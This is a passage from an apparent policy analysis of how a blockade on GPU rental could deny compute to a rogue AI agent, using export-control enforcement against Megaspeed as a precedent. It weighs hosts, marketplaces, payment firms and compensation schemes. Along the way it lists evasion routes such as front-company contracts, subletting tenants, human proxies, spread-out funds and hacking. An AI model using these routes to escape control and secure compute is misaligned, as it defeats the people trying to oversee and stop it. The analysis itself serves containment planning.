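A shortage helps most against an agent that has just escaped, because the agent has no contract or history with any host and has to queue behind established customers. During a shortage, a host also loses little money by obeying a warning to refuse or evict an agent, since it can rent the machine to the next customer in the queue.

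An agent that already has a contract is in a much better position, because a shortage doesn't remove existing tenants. If it had signed a one-year contract through a front company in October 2025, it could have kept its machines through the worst of the shortage. Keeping them the whole time would have looked normal, because other customers were also holding on to machines between jobs. A host could still evict the agent after identifying it.

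An agent that obtained compute during a glut may benefit from it for a year or more after prices recover, so the current state of the market only partly indicates how hard a blockade would be to enforce.

Subletting can undo much of the protection that a shortage gives against an agent newly seeking compute. Suppose that in a shortage 5% of the 323 hosts have room, and each of these has a 3% chance of accepting the agent. The blockade then works 62% of the time. If 300 tenants also sublet, and half of them have room and the same 3% chance of accepting, the blockade works only 0.7% of the time. That is about the same as if half the hosts had room and no tenants sublet.

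No one has counted the tenants who sublet, so the figure of 300 could be much too high or too low. These tenants are also harder to warn than hosts because they don't appear on lists of GPU clouds and may have no security staff.

A shortage may also push agents towards hacking, which a blockade of paying customers can't prevent.

### Did export controls keep Chinese companies away from Nvidia's chips?

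The nearest real test of a compute blockade is the US attempt to keep advanced Nvidia chips from Chinese companies. The US has restricted sales of the chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies responded partly by renting chips in other countries and using them remotely, which the export rules didn't stop.

The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia, including Malaysia. It is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China in violation of US export controls, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Singapore has also investigated possible false declarations about servers shipped through the country to Malaysia. A headline published with The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote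 Access Rule* links Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former head, to more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China.

At 2024 server prices of about $33,000 per GPU, $7 billion would buy roughly 200,000 H100s. The real mix of chips was probably different, but a rogue agent would need only eight or 16 GPUs. If a trade this large could continue for years, a single server could easily escape attention.

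Enforcement against Megaspeed was slow even though the authorities knew the company's name. The US Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US agents inspected the company's sites with Singapore's police. The rule on remote access came 17 months later.

Part of the delay was political. ABC News reports that the US Treasury secretary accused the Commerce Department of acting late, and that President Trump suggested Commerce may have waited to avoid upsetting relations with China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Governments have no trade relationship with a rogue AI agent to protect, so they would probably agree to act against it sooner.

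The number of hosts that served Chinese companies is also weak evidence of how many would knowingly serve a rogue agent. Megaspeed's customers were companies with addresses, bank accounts and lawyers, so they could sign a contract much more easily than an agent could. Much of the renting was lawful until November 2026, so many hosts weren't defying a ban. The new rule includes claims about the legal status of past rentals, but Morrison Foerster calls these "contestable".

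Chinese companies also needed thousands of GPUs, which are hard to hide. A rogue agent would be easier to overlook than these companies but less able to prove its identity. It isn't obvious which difference matters more.

After the rule took effect, hosts began looking for new tenants for about 300 megawatts of capacity. This is more encouraging for a blockade, because it suggests that many hosts will drop profitable customers when the law requires it. However, the rule gave them three months, and a blockade would need them to act in days.

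Enforcement against one group of customers can also make a host more eager to find others. Some owners are selling their chips instead of renting them out, and those chips may end up with hosts that no US company or agency can easily influence.

Black-market prices might show whether the controls are working, but they are hard to interpret. Reports that they doubled in the first half of 2026 have no traceable source. Even if they doubled, the general shortage could explain much of the rise, since the legal price of a one-year H100 rental rose by about 40% between October 2025 and April 2026.

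### Who could make small hosts comply?

Governments can fine a hyperscaler, but they may struggle to find a small host with three servers in a rented office. Businesses that small hosts depend on could enforce the blockade instead.

| Business | Small hosts it can reach | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Those that want new chips | Refuse to supply them | Little hold over owners of old or second-hand chips |
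| Lenders | Those with loans | Require customer checks as a loan condition | They also want the machines full |
| Data-centre landlords | Those that lease space | Cut the power or end the lease | Every customer of the host loses service |
| Marketplaces | Those that list machines there | Screen customers for all of their hosts | Customers can move to a laxer marketplace |
| Payment firms | Those that take cards or stablecoins | Block or freeze payments | Some hosts accept other cryptocurrencies |

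Marketplaces look most useful against an agent that rents by the hour. One good check at sign-up could cover thousands of machines. It would also leave fewer businesses making their own decisions, and that number matters in the refusal model. But a marketplace that screens more carefully may lose customers during a glut, when it most needs them.

Payment firms could act fastest after a warning. The issuer of a stablecoin such as USDC can freeze the coins at a particular address, and card companies can block an account. Either step stops the agent from using those funds to pay any host, including hosts that ignored the warning. An agent could prepare by keeping money in several forms or paying a person to rent GPUs on its behalf.

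Nvidia has the best record of using its power, since it cut off Megaspeed and now asks neoclouds for customer lists. But it also profits from selling to hosts with doubtful customers. ABC News reported that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head.

Chipmakers could also set minimum standards for the hosts they promote. When Patel and colleagues found companies without basic security certification on AMD's list of cloud partners, AMD said it was investigating and would help raise standards. The certification concerns data security rather than customer identity, but AMD could also require hosts on the list to check who their customers are.

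Lenders and landlords are less promising. Lenders care mostly about repayment. A landlord can shut down a host that refuses to evict an agent, but doing so would disrupt innocent customers and might get the landlord sued. An agent's human helpers could also look for a landlord that asks few questions.

Governments could instead attach legal obligations to the chips. Morrison Foerster explains that the November rule still applies when a chip changes hands or its owner starts using it for a different purpose, even if that owner wasn't part of the original sale. A rule on customer checks could also follow the chips to hosts that buy them second-hand, though someone would still need to enforce it abroad.

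None of these businesses has tried to enforce a blockade against an AI agent. They might act quickly in an emergency, but only if someone has already worked out how to warn them and what they should do.

### Would paying hosts be cheaper in a glut?

A government could pay hosts to leave machines idle so that a rogue agent couldn't rent them. This would cost less per machine in a glut, because owners would give up less income. If an eight-GPU server would otherwise be rented 60% of the time at $2 per GPU-hour, with running costs of $0.15 per GPU-hour, its owner gives up about $6,400 over 30 days. At $2.95 and 95% utilisation, the owner gives up about $15,300.

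The total cost of keeping servers empty would probably be higher in a glut because many more would be idle. Keeping 1,000 servers empty at the lower rate would cost $6.4 million a month, compared with less than $0.8 million for 50 servers at the higher rate. If the H200s that Anthropic is giving up were kept empty, the lost rent would be about $180 million a month.

Paying owners to leave their GPUs idle would also keep weak hosts in business and attract new ones. The scheme would fail if a few owners rented to the agent instead. Many of the payments would be for machines that would have been idle anyway.

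Compensating hosts for honest customers they turn away by mistake would be much cheaper. At the earlier figures, 1,000 mistaken refusals of month-long rentals would cost about $8.5 million in a glut and $0.8 million in a shortage. Compensation would remove much of the financial reason to ignore a warning, but hosts would have to show that they had lost a customer.
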